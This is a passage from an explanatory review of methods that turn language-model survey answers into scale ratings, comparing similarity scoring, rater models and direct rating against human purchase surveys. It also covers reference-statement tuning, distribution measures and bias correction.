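Maier and colleagues use short statements that are generic enough to fit any consumer product. This avoids a problem that concrete details can cause in reference statements, as they do in a rater's examples. If only the statement for a score of 2 mentioned price, products that prompt comments about price could drop in the ranking. Neither study tested the other's statements, so it is unclear which style works better for purchase surveys.

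Averaging over six sets of statements also avoids having to pick one. The best single set differed between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and for each model it changed when the researchers described the product in text instead of showing an image. With GPT-4o and images, the best set reached a correlation attainment of 91.9%, compared with 90.2% for the average of all six, but its KS similarity was lower, at 0.82 compared with 0.88.

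Maier and colleagues acknowledge that they optimized their sets of reference statements by hand for the 57 surveys on which they report results, so it is unclear how well the sets would work elsewhere. Such tuning can make a method look better than it is through luck alone. Suppose a researcher tries ten sets that would all reach an attainment of 85% in the long run, and each measured result has a chance error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the ten results will be 89.6% on average. The inflation is smaller if the choice of surveys raises or lowers the results for all the sets together.

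Tuned statements, like the examples in a rater's prompt, can compensate for faults in the synthetic answers. The statements for 5 express an intention to buy, or only a possible one, which can be milder than the "definitely yes" at the top of a typical human scale. Maier and colleagues explain that this wording adapts the scale to the way models write. If synthetic shoppers are more reserved than people, a mild statement for 5 brings the synthetic panel closer to the human one, but the synthetic scores may then overstate what the texts express.

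KS similarity is probably more exposed to this than correlation attainment, because wording that shifts every product's scores towards the usual human distribution would improve nearly all the KS results without improving the ranking of the products.

The remedy is to tune the statements on some surveys and report results only on others. Maier and colleagues split their surveys this way for a competing method, LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees to predict ratings from facts about people and products. In each of 300 rounds, they trained it on 28 surveys and tested it on the other 29. They also tested similarity scoring on those 29 surveys, but they had already tuned its statements on all 57.

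A researcher cannot tune the statements by hand in 300 independent rounds, because what they learned in one round would carry over to the next. A program could instead choose from a fixed pool of statement sets in each round, using only the tuning surveys. This would still test the statements only on other personal care products, so a claim about insurance or holidays would need surveys on those subjects.

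A little evidence comes from a question other than purchase intent. Maier and colleagues wrote three new sets of reference statements for a question about how relevant the product was. With Gemini, the correlation attainment of similarity scoring was 82% on this question, against 91% for purchase intent. Rater-model scoring of the same texts stayed at 91 to 92%, so the texts are unlikely to have caused the drop. It could come from less polished statements, from averaging over three sets instead of six, or from the question being harder for embeddings.

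*Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, from the German market research institute NIM, tested similarity scoring on attitudes to brands. The scores varied more than direct ratings but less than real people's answers, and they were still too positive. The simulated people and the questions were both different from those in the purchase surveys, so the test does not isolate the effect of tuning, but it shows that the realistic distributions in those surveys may not carry over to other subjects.

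### A procedure for a new question

Suppose a survey asks, "How much do you trust your bank?" These are two possible sets of reference statements.

| Score | Plain set | Concrete set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I don't trust them at all." | "I'd never leave my savings with them." |
| 2 | "I don't trust them much." | "I'd want a second opinion on anything they told me." |
| 3 | "I'm not sure whether I trust them." | "They might be fine, but I couldn't say." |
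| 4 | "I trust them on most things." | "I'd follow their advice nearly every time." |
| 5 | "I trust them completely." | "I'd put everything I have in their hands." |

The concrete set has more varied wording, but only its first statement mentions savings. An answer such as "My savings have been safe with them for years" could therefore get too low a score. Mentioning savings in all five statements, or in none, would reduce that risk.

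1. Draft about six sets in the language that the respondents use, including both plain and concrete ones. Within each set, keep the subject and length as constant as possible.
2. Shuffle the statements and ask two people to rate each from 1 to 5. Rewrite any statement that they do not place at its intended point.
3. Score each statement as if it were an answer, using the other sets. Scoring it with its own set is too easy, because its similarity to itself is always 1. With six sets, each of the 30 statements gets five scores. Rewrite statements that repeatedly land on the wrong point. The formula of Maier and colleagues pulls scores towards the middle, so with that formula check that the five means within a set rise in order.
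4. Run the tests for negation, hedging and irrelevant text, and rewrite the statements if they fail.
5. Collect answers from the synthetic respondents and have people rate them. Put half of the rated answers in a tuning part and half in a test part. For a survey about several banks, keep all the answers about one bank in the same part, so that near-copies of a tuning answer do not turn up in the test.
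6. Use the tuning part to compare the individual sets, their average, two or three embedding models and a few temperatures. If the best options differ by only a few answers, choose the average of all the sets and a temperature from the middle of the range that works well.
7. Fix every choice and score the test part once. If the result is poor and the statements need rewriting, collect new answers for the next test.
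8. If the aim is to reproduce human panels, hold back whole surveys as well, and calculate KS similarity and correlation attainment only on those.

The test part needs to be fairly large. Vera Pichardo repeatedly tuned the temperature on a random 70% of his answers and scored the remaining 30%, about 21 answers. The middle 95% of the exact-match rates ran from 48% to 81%. With 150 test answers, a rate of 65% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

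## Results against 57 human purchase surveys

The claim that similarity scoring reaches 90% of human test-retest reliability comes from an October 2025 study by Maier and colleagues at the consultancy PyMC Labs and at Colgate-Palmolive. The study is also the main direct comparison of similarity scoring with direct rating and rater-model scoring.

Each of the 57 surveys tested one idea for a new personal care product. In each survey, 150 to 400 people in the United States saw a slide describing the product, often with a picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it. The surveys had 9,300 participants in all, and nobody took part in more than one.

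The researchers gave every participant a synthetic counterpart with the same known characteristics. Most surveys recorded age, gender and location, fewer recorded income, and only nine recorded ethnicity. The model saw the same slide and answered each prompt twice. It replied with a number in one set of runs and a short text in another. A rater model and similarity scoring each converted the texts into scale scores.

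Maier and colleagues used GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025. They had also tried Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and kept these two because they responded most consistently across all types of experiment. Because they chose the models after these trials, the results may be somewhat better than another model would have produced.

### The main results

The table gives the results for product images and full personas. Similarity scores are averages over six sets of reference statements. The last two columns describe each method's 57 mean ratings.

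| Model | Method | Correlation attainment | KS similarity | Average product mean | Standard deviation of product means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct rating | 82% | 0.26 | 2.96 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | Rater model | 85% | 0.72 | 3.67 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | Similarity | 90% | 0.88 | 3.77 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Direct rating | 80% | 0.39 | 3.17 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rater model | 92% | 0.59 | 3.33 | 0.75 |
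| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Similarity | 91% | 0.80 | 3.51 | 0.42 |
| People | | | | 4.0 | 0.1 or 0.2 |

Similarity scoring came much closer to the human distributions than the other methods did, with both models. Neither text method was clearly better at ranking products. Similarity scoring led by five points with GPT-4o, and the rater model led by one or two points with Gemini.

The GPT-4o means correlated with the human means at 0.72 under similarity scoring and 0.69 under the rater model. With only 57 products, a gap this small is weak evidence that similarity scoring is better. A correlation of 0.72 across 57 products has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.83. The difference between the methods is less uncertain than either correlation, because both methods scored the same texts for the same products, but the study reports no interval for it.

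The correlation of 0.72 also helps to interpret the 90% attainment. Its square is 0.52, so the synthetic means account for about half of the variation in the human means. Part of the rest is sampling noise, which no method could predict.

The synthetic panels also exaggerated the differences between products. Under similarity scoring with GPT-4o, the product means had a standard deviation of 0.31, against 0.1 or 0.2 for people (the study gives both figures). If the human figure is 0.2, a product that scores 0.30 higher than another in the synthetic panel should be expected to score only about 0.14 higher among people:

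0.30 × 0.72 × (0.2 / 0.31) = 0.14.

With the rater model, the same synthetic gap would correspond to a human gap of about 0.08. Maier and colleagues suggest that the synthetic shoppers are less prone than people to rate everything favourably, which could help companies tell weak ideas from strong ones. That may be right, but the study has no sales data to test it, and a model that overreacts to product descriptions would produce the same pattern.

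### Direct ratings could already rank the products

When asked for a number, the models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas people mostly chose 4 or 5. This explains the very low KS similarity. A panel that answered only 3 would score 0.25 against the human distribution used earlier to illustrate that measure, which is almost exactly what GPT-4o scored.

The occasional 2s and 4s were enough to rank the products. Suppose 180 of 200 synthetic shoppers give each of two products a 3. If the other 20 give the first product a 4 and the second a 2, the means are 3.10 and 2.90. These means may put the products in the right order even though the distributions are unrealistic.

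Maier and colleagues changed the prompt to push the models' answers towards the top of the scale. This brought the distributions slightly closer to the human ones but made the ranking worse.

They also repeated most of the experiments with only the text of each slide, which GPT-4o had transcribed.

| Text-only products | GPT-4o attainment | GPT-4o KS similarity | Gemini attainment | Gemini KS similarity |
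|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 90% | 0.36 | 68% | 0.45 |
| Rater model | 69% | 0.64 | 74% | 0.62 |
| Similarity | 83% | 0.84 | 73% | 0.80 |

Without the images, GPT-4o's direct ratings ranked the products better than either text method, and about as well as similarity scoring had with images. (At a higher temperature the figure was 89%.) The ratings also varied more between products, with a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 0.11. But Gemini's direct ratings became less accurate, so leaving out the images does not always improve direct rating.

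The study describes the loss from removing the images as mild for most experiments, but it was often substantial for the methods that used free text. Attainment fell by 15 points for the rater model with GPT-4o and by about 18 points for both text methods with Gemini.

These runs weaken the case for free text when the aim is only to rank products. Direct rating with GPT-4o reached 82 to 90% attainment, depending on how the product was presented, and similarity scoring reached 83 to 90%. Free text has a much clearer advantage in the distribution of ratings, but it needs closer examination.

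### Better distributions without a persona

Maier and colleagues left out the description of the person in three sets of runs, including the one used earlier to show the limits of KS similarity.

| No persona | Rater-model attainment | Rater-model KS similarity | Similarity-scoring attainment | Similarity-scoring KS similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 41% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.91 |
| Gemini, text | 58% | 0.62 | 57% | 0.91 |
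| Gemini, images | 64% | 0.67 | 15.5% | 0.91 |

Under similarity scoring, removing the persona improved the distributions but worsened the ranking every time. With Gemini and images, KS similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91, while attainment fell from 91% to 15.5%.

People liked nearly every product, so KS similarity on these surveys is weak evidence of whether a method responds to the product. Even the product means from the Gemini run with images looked realistic, averaging 3.94 with a standard deviation of 0.08, close to the human figures, but they correlated with the human means at only 0.14.

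The rater model did much better on the same texts, with a correlation of 0.53, so the texts must have contained information about the ranking that similarity scoring lost. One plausible reason is that almost all the answers were favourable, so the embeddings had only differences of degree to pick up, such as "probably" against "definitely". But the two methods were within about six points of each other in both text-only runs, so this one result does not establish a general weakness in similarity scoring.

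This result shows that averaging over several sets of reference statements is not always safe. The best single set reached 50% attainment on these texts, the figure quoted in the study's main text, but a researcher without human data would not have known which set to choose.

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested a similar idea with survey questions that let people tick several options. He had models answer as up to 500 people with stated characteristics, then separately asked the same models directly what share of the population would tick each option. The panels' results differed from the published shares by 12.4 percentage points on average. The direct estimates were off by 6.3 points and were more accurate in all nine comparisons. Matching a published distribution is therefore poor evidence that a panel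 simulates its members.

The higher attainment with personas has two possible explanations. A persona may give the model a reason to reject a product, such as a tight budget, and so bring out real differences between products. But the personas also reflect who took part in each survey, which can affect the survey's mean rating whatever the product is. For example, if people with money worries rate products 0.3 points lower on average, a survey with 20 percentage points more of them than another will have a mean 0.06 points lower, which is a third or more of the standard deviation of the human means. A synthetic panel that copies each survey's participants can predict this difference, which raises its attainment. Showing every product to the same personas would remove the effect, although the human means would then also need adjusting for differences between their samples.

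### One method returns distributions and the other whole numbers

In this study the rater model gave each answer a single whole number, while similarity scoring gave it a distribution. This favors similarity scoring on KS similarity because its formula creates spread even when the shoppers do not differ, as in the earlier example of 200 identical answers.

Spreading a rater's whole-number ratings over neighboring points can give them the same advantage without adding any information. In the invented panel below, half of each rating's probability stays on the original point and a quarter moves to each adjacent point. At the ends of the scale, the quarter with no adjacent point to move to stays on the original point. The shares are percentages.

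| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | KS similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 5 | 17 | 40 | 35 | |
| Rater model | 0 | 15 | 10 | 70 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Rater model, blurred | 3.75 | 10 | 26.25 | 38.75 | 21.25 | 0.85 |

The blurring raises KS similarity from 0.70 to 0.85, an increase about as large as the gap between the two methods with GPT-4o. It uses no information about the shoppers or the product, and it lowers the mean only from 3.65 to 3.64.

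The results for the question about product relevance fit this objection. The rater model ranked the products better (91% attainment against 82%) but had a lower KS similarity (0.62 against 0.81), so the method that extracted more information about the products scored worse on the distribution measure.

The rater model's use of whole numbers probably only partly explains its poor distributions. Its product means were also further from the human means than those from similarity scoring. With Gemini, the rater model's product means averaged 3.33 and varied widely, so some products must have received many low ratings that people did not give them. The similarity formula pulls such ratings towards the middle of the scale, which moves them closer to the human answers on these surveys but would be a disadvantage for a product that people strongly disliked.

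Doudkin tested how much the answer format can matter. He asked each simulated person either to tick the options that applied or to give a probability for every option. The three surveys whose populations matched his panels gave 128 combinations of one option and one model's panel. In 66 of these, no simulated person ticked the option. With probabilities, no option was left at zero. Where there was no limit on the number of ticks, using probabilities also cut the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points. He calls these measurement effects, since the people in the real surveys ticked boxes rather than giving probabilities.

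Some evidence suggests that similarity scoring widens the distribution even without this advantage. In NIM's soft-drink study, each answer received only the scale point whose reference statements were most similar to it, and the scores still varied more than direct ratings. But scoring errors also add variation, so the wider spread may not reflect real differences between the simulated people.

A fairer comparison would have both methods produce a probability for each scale point. The rater model could give these probabilities directly, or a researcher could spread each of its whole-number ratings across nearby scale points, choosing the amount of spread on half of the surveys and comparing the methods on the other half. If similarity scoring still came closer to the human distributions, output format alone would not explain its advantage.

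This objection applies less to the ranking results, because averaging over hundreds of answers restores much of the information lost to rounding. However, the researchers tuned the reference statements on these same surveys, which may have improved the rankings from similarity scoring more than those from the rater model.

### The LightGBM baseline

Maier and colleagues used LightGBM, a decision-tree program, to check whether the language models' answers depended on anything beyond basic facts. Its inputs were each person's age, gender, income, region and ethnicity where available, and each product's category, price tier and source, but not the product description.

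| GPT-4o and LightGBM on the test halves | Correlation attainment | KS similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 65% | 0.80 |
| Rater model | 83% | 0.72 |
| Similarity | 88% | 0.88 |

Both language-model methods ranked the products better than LightGBM, which suggests that GPT-4o drew useful information from the slides. This is one of the study's more persuasive results, since GPT-4o had no human ratings to learn from. It does not show that language models beat trained programs in general, because LightGBM ran with its default settings, learned from only about 28 products in each round and could not read the descriptions. A trained program that could read them would be a stronger comparison.

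LightGBM's KS similarity is harder to interpret. According to the study, it predicted a rating for each person. If it predicted only the most probable rating, it had the same disadvantage as the rater model.

The study does not report the KS similarity of a baseline that predicts the average human distribution for every survey. That baseline, which ignores both the product and the person, scored 0.92 in the earlier example. If it scores about as high on the real surveys, similarity scoring's 0.88 would not beat it.

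### Subgroup results

Maier and colleagues also compared average ratings by type of person and type of product. Younger and older people were less likely to want the products than middle-aged people. GPT-4o reproduced this pattern, while Gemini reproduced the lower ratings only for younger people. People with money worries also gave lower ratings, and both models reproduced this. GPT-4o reacted especially strongly to an income description that included the words "in danger".

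The synthetic panels were also broadly right about which product categories, price tiers and sources people preferred. They were less accurate about differences by gender and region, although neither made much difference to the human ratings. The researchers also report that the models did not consistently reproduce patterns by ethnicity, and they advise caution with subgroup results.

These averages pool all 57 products. They can show that people with less money give lower ratings overall, but not whether the model correctly predicts which products those people would prefer. A company choosing a product for a particular group would need to know that. The study reports only panel-level results, although it could also have compared each participant with the matching synthetic shopper.

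### Other topics and newer models

No full replication with current models seems to have appeared. The studies that come closest change several things at once.

NIM published its soft-drink study in April 2026 but still used GPT-4o. It asked 461 American consumers and their synthetic counterparts about eight brands, four of them well known, and had them rate their attitudes on a seven-point scale. Direct ratings missed the real answers by 1.2 points on average and were too positive, especially for the well-known brands. In the purchase surveys, direct ratings had been about a point too low. So the bias of direct ratings depends on the topic, and a correction learned from one survey could make the results of another less accurate.

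*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) is a smaller study with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. It asked 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreens, then had the model simulate the women and converted its answers to ratings using six sets of reference statements. The best version differed from the women's ratings by 0.867 points on average. A simple regression trained on other participants, using background, sunscreen habits and product features, differed by 0.863 points.

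Because the regression could learn from human ratings, a tie is a decent result for the simulation. But the tie also shows that a newer model may add little once a company has surveyed even a hundred people. Three products are too few to test a ranking. The researchers also collected direct ratings but do not report how these ratings compared with similarity scoring.

Newer models may not produce more varied answers either. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that survey answers became less varied when models reasoned before answering, possibly because the models committed to one justification as they reasoned. Many current models reason by default, so results from GPT-4o may not apply to them.

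More capable models also do not always beat simple methods at predicting people's answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small some of a person's answers and had them predict the rest. In a survey about light electric vehicles, none of the models beat a baseline built on embedding similarity when given 20% of the answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat it when given half.

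### Errors that no conversion can repair

Several 2026 audits compared synthetic respondents with the real people they were meant to represent. The audits mostly used closed questions, so they do not test similarity scoring. Their main finding concerns the opinions the model attributes to a person, and changing how text answers are converted into scores would not change those opinions.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 European Social Survey participants from 28 countries. For each participant, the models answered 15 questions about attitudes. The descriptions accounted for 19% of the variance in the real answers but produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the synthetic answers, measured on the same scale. The models answered as a typical person with that profile would, and their answers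 correlated with the actual person's at only 0.28 and 0.26.

Suppose two women have the same age, income and region, but one would give a product a 2 and the other a 5. If the model writes nearly the same text for both, a rater model will give them the same number and similarity scoring will give them the same distribution. That distribution may include both 2 and 5, so the panel can look realistic, but you can't tell from it which woman would buy. Asking the model again does not help much, because Suchecki and Florès found that variation between repeated runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the descriptions left unexplained.

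When models rely too heavily on the description, they also distort comparisons between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an American survey and an international one. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the synthetic answers. Across the questions tested, the models exaggerated differences between groups by a factor of two to four. A team using the models to find the most favourable group would have chosen the wrong one in at least half the cases. The larger models were no better. GPT-4o's strong reaction to the words "in danger" may be a small example of the same problem.

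Language models can also get the relations between answers wrong. *Plausible but Not Valid* scored 37 models on how well they reproduced the patterns in a workplace questionnaire, including correlations between questions and differences between groups. The best model scored 0.81, about the same as a statistical model that used no language model and was trained on other employees' answers (0.82). The real answers of the same people scored 0.89. The language models also produced four indirect effects that were absent from the human data. In an indirect effect, one attitude appears to influence another through a third. Rater models and similarity scoring convert one answer at a time, so they cannot detect such false patterns.

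Synthetic shoppers can give the wrong reasons even when their ratings are about right. Maier and colleagues suggest using the shoppers' detailed comments to improve products. Pandey and Jajoo compared such reasons with those of real women, and found that their simulated women mentioned 56% of the reasons the real women gave in favour of a sunscreen but only 23% of the objections. One real woman doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect her skin. The model tended to miss such objections because it repeated the selling points on the slide. A company that relied on its comments might keep a feature that puts customers off.

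## Accuracy and bias on texts with known ratings

The purchase surveys tested the synthetic texts and their conversion to scores together. In early 2026, Vera Pichardo ran two tests of the conversion alone, one on human-written answers and one on answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. All the answers already had reference ratings.

### Human-written answers

The first test used the 69 answers on which he had also compared settings for similarity scoring.

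| Method | Exact match | Within one point | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as rater | 60 (87%) | 69 (100%) | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o as rater | 57 (83%) | 69 (100%) | 0.17 |
| Similarity, OpenAI embeddings | 53 (77%) | 69 (100%) | 0.23 |
| Similarity, Voyage embeddings | 46 (67%) | 63 (91%) | 0.42 |

The similarity results use the temperature that worked best on these same answers, so they look slightly better than they should. At the temperature chosen in the pilot, the Voyage figure is 65%.

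Claude's lead of 14 answers over similarity scoring with Voyage's embeddings is too large to be luck. But Claude leads similarity scoring with OpenAI's embeddings by only seven answers, and GPT-4o leads it by only four. So this test alone doesn't establish that a rater model beats similarity scoring with a good embedding model.

Ambiguous answers explain only part of similarity scoring's errors. Vera Pichardo had marked 40 of the answers as clear, such as one that begins "Absolutely awful." With Voyage's embeddings and the pilot temperature, similarity scoring missed 12 of those 40, half of all its misses.

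One person set the reference ratings, so some of the raters' apparent errors may be errors in those ratings. Claude alone was right on eight answers, GPT-4o alone on five, and both were wrong on four. The two models gave identical ratings to 56 answers, so they must have given the same wrong rating to each of those four. Either the models share a weakness or a second person would have agreed with them. Claude's 87% is also within the estimated ceiling of 87–90%, so the test can show little about whether a newer rater would do better.

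The raters may have had an advantage because their prompt included the survey question, which similarity scoring never used. Vera Pichardo repeated the ratings without the question, and exact matches rose from 60 to 62 for Claude and from 55 (its result with question-specific labels) to 59 for GPT-4o. He suggests that the question had drawn the models' attention away from the answer, but gains of two and four answers are too small to establish that. The question was not the reason for the raters' lead, because without it Claude was still nine answers ahead of the better similarity scorer and GPT-4o was six ahead.

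### Answers written by Claude

The second test was closer to real use because a model wrote the texts. For each of the 69 cases, Claude wrote five answers meant to express the same rating in different styles, such as blunt, hedging or informal, for a total of 345 texts. The prompt described the intended feeling with scale labels such as "Very dissatisfied" and left out the reference statements, so Claude could not copy their wording.

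Claude then rated all the texts at temperature 0, and similarity scoring used Voyage's embeddings to rate them. Vera Pichardo had preregistered the test, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting any data. He later added GPT-4o as a second rater. The mean squared errors in the last column can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Scorer | Exact match | Within one point | Signed bias | Error variance | Mean squared error |
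|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 100% | −0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 100% | −0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Similarity, Voyage | 50% | 90% | +0.08 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Claude's errors never exceeded one point, so its bias and exact-match rate also show how often it rated too high or too low. It rated about 25% of the texts one point too low and only 2% one point too high. Similarity scoring made larger errors in both directions, and they nearly cancelled out.

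The comparison probably understates what similarity scoring can do, because Vera Pichardo did not repeat it with OpenAI's embeddings, which had matched ten percentage points more of the human-written answers.

The reference ratings are also less certain here. Nobody read the 345 texts to check their ratings, so errors are measured against the rating Claude was asked to express. If Claude wrote a harsher text than the prompt requested, a rater that scored it correctly would be counted as wrong. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) found that models matched a requested intensity much less accurately when the prompts used one fixed set of intensity words than when researchers had selected the words for the attribute. Texts that missed the requested rating would also help explain why exact match fell by about the same amount for both methods,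 14 points for Claude and 15 for similarity scoring.

Claude's errors were concentrated in texts meant to express a 2. Its mean error on these was −0.66, so it must have rated at least two thirds of them as 1. It had almost no bias at the ends of the scale. Vera Pichardo suggests that the writer, run at a temperature of 0.7, used vivid language that the rater, run at 0, read conservatively. But a conservative reading of a vivid complaint would move the rating towards the middle, from 2 to 3, and these errors went towards 1. A simpler possibility is that the complaints Claude meant to be mild came out stronger. Human ratings of those texts alone would do much to settle the question.

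Models have given low ratings in other studies too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with human raters on seven sets of graded criteria, covering essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On six of the seven, every model gave lower ratings on average than people did. In the purchase surveys, rater models also scored the same texts lower than similarity scoring did, by 0.10 points with GPT-4o and 0.18 with Gemini.

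### Whether rating its own text biased Claude

Vera Pichardo wanted to test for circularity. He argues that a model rating an answer it wrote is like a student marking their own exam. The GPT-4o ratings are evidence against circularity as the main cause of the pattern. GPT-4o had not written the texts, yet its error variance was nearly the same as Claude's, and it gave 296 of the 345 texts the same rating as Claude did.

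Self-rating could still explain part of the gap between the biases of −0.23 and −0.15. A general difference between the two raters could also explain part of it, since Claude tended to rate human-written answers too low as well, with a mean error of about −0.10. Separating the two explanations would require a second set of texts written by GPT-4o and ratings of both sets by both models.

Other research suggests that what a rater is told about a text's author can affect the score more than who actually wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models assessed sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared pool, so writing style could not reveal the source. The models did not favour their own selections when the source was hidden. Labelling a selection as the rater's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true, and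 crediting it to another model lowered the score. A rater's prompt should therefore not mention who or what wrote the answer.

Style and quality are harder to remove from ordinary text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested whether judges prefer their own outputs only because the wording is familiar. Among the texts most predictable to each judge, the preference remained clear on a coding benchmark but nearly disappeared on a medical one.

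The agreement between Claude and GPT-4o is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Their exact-match rates and 296 identical ratings imply that they made the same error on about 65 texts, roughly 70% of Claude's errors. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared at most 23. Either the two models misread these texts in the same way, or the texts did not express the rating requested for them.

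Models from different companies often share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right in 91 to 93% of cases, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

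*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*],

which gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 for these three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors overlap more among models that are individually accurate. Having GPT-4o check Claude is therefore much less of a safeguard than having a person check it.

Agreement may also be lower on other concepts, as it often was on those that Licht and colleagues tested.

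### Small error variance and false precision

Vera Pichardo calls the raters' low error variance "compression" and concludes that any rating pipeline built on language models will produce "artificially precise ratings that underestimate measurement uncertainty". His data do not support this, because he measured the variance of the errors, which would be zero for a perfect scorer. Claude's error variance was low (0.21) because its ratings were nearly always right or one point off. Similarity scoring made larger mistakes, which raised its variance to 0.87, and there is no reason to think those mistakes reflect the uncertainty in the text more accurately.

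A scorer has false precision if its scores are presented with more certainty than its accuracy justifies. A rating alone can't be tested for this because it includes no statement of uncertainty to compare with the errors. A researcher can still create false precision by running a rater several times at a temperature of 0 and treating the identical ratings as proof of accuracy. Repeatability does not show accuracy, since similarity scoring is just as repeatable and was wrong on half of the texts.

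Similarity scoring does produce a confidence measure, but its average was higher on Claude's answers than on the human-written ones (0.57 against 0.50), while exact match was lower (50% against 65%). Vera Pichardo attributes the higher confidence to cleaner language in the generated texts. A researcher who relied on the measure would have wrongly expected the scores for Claude's answers to be more accurate.

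Rater models' token probabilities can be overconfident too. *CORDIAL* (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 predict star ratings from Amazon reviews. The model's most probable rating was correct for 66 to 75% of reviews, depending on the product type. The study also scored the probability the model gave to the correct rating, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. On three of four datasets, including one of transcribed video segments, the model scored worse than if it had given every rating the same probability. A small, older model may be an extreme case, but anyone who uses a rater's probabilities to measure uncertainty should check them against human ratings first.

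### When a low bias matters more than scatter

For an individual answer, Claude was clearly the better scorer, with a mean squared error of 0.27 against 0.88. An average over many answers is different, because only the random errors average out. With bias *b*, error variance *v* and *n* independent errors, the expected squared error of the average is

*b*² + *v*/*n*.

For Claude this is 0.053 + 0.213/*n*, and for similarity scoring it is 0.006 + 0.870/*n*. The two are equal when *n* = 0.657/0.0465, or about 14. The table gives the square roots, which are typical errors in scale points.

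| Number of answers | 1 | 5 | 14 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Similarity | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

On these assumptions, similarity scoring would estimate the mean of a 100-person panel about twice as accurately as Claude. This is the best argument for similarity scoring in the experiment, but it depends on the bias of +0.08 applying to the survey in question, which is doubtful.

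The +0.08 is an average over eight topics, but a survey question concerns only one. Vera Pichardo reports the average difference for each topic between Claude's ratings and the similarity scores, which ranges from −1.02 (Claude lower) for ease to +0.56 for importance. Pichardo does not report each method's bias by topic, but it can be estimated because nearly all of Claude's errors were exactly one point too low. On ease, Claude matched the known rating exactly 82% of the time, which implies a bias of about −0.18. Since its ratings averaged 1.02 points below the similarity scores, similarity scoring's bias must have been about +0.84.

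| Topic | Claude, exact match | Similarity, exact match | Claude, estimated bias | Similarity, estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 82% | 49% | −0.18 | +0.84 |
| Satisfaction | 70% | 36% | −0.30 | +0.26 |
| Agreement | 83% | 53% | −0.17 | +0.21 |
| Trust | 76% | 53% | −0.24 | +0.20 |
| Purchase intent | 57% | 70% | −0.43 | −0.08 |
| Value | 80% | 50% | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Likelihood | 53% | 57% | −0.47 | −0.24 |
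| Importance | 84% | 38% | −0.16 | −0.72 |

The estimates are approximate because about seven of Claude's errors went in the opposite direction. Still, they show that similarity scoring rated ease far too high and importance far too low, and that these errors largely cancelled in the overall average. Ignoring sign, its bias within a topic averaged about 0.35 points, compared with 0.27 for Claude. In a survey about how easy a website is to use, adding respondents would not bring similarity scoring's average close to the right answer.

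The main exception is purchase intent, where similarity scoring had the smaller bias and matched the known rating on more texts. This is consistent with its good results in the purchase surveys. But it matched only five more texts out of 40, and those 40 came from only eight cases. All eight topics concern consumer experiences described in English, so the table can't be used to predict the biases on a question about immigration or health.

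The test set also favoured similarity scoring because it contained roughly equal numbers of texts at each rating. Vera Pichardo found that similarity scoring pulled scores towards the middle of the scale. On a balanced set, the scores that are too high for texts rated 1 offset those that are too low for texts rated 5. Maier and colleagues found that real purchase ratings average about 4.0. If every score moved a fifth of the way towards 3, the bias would be zero on a balanced set but −0.20 on a panel averaging 4.0.

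Errors within one panel may also be correlated. If 200 synthetic shoppers praise the same product in similar words, similarity scoring will tend to mis-score them all in the same way, and adding more shoppers will not average out the error. With the figures above, if each method's errors correlated at more than about 0.07 across answers, similarity scoring would never become more accurate than Claude, however large the panel.

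### Correcting a rater's bias

A researcher who has human ratings for some of the texts can measure a scorer's bias and subtract it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out such a correction for yes-or-no labels, under the name prediction-powered inference. The same subtraction works for ratings:

corrected mean = mean score of the panel − mean of (score − human rating) on the labelled texts.

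If Claude's ratings for a panel average 3.60 and its ratings of the labelled texts were 0.23 points too low on average, the corrected mean is 3.60 + 0.23 = 3.83.

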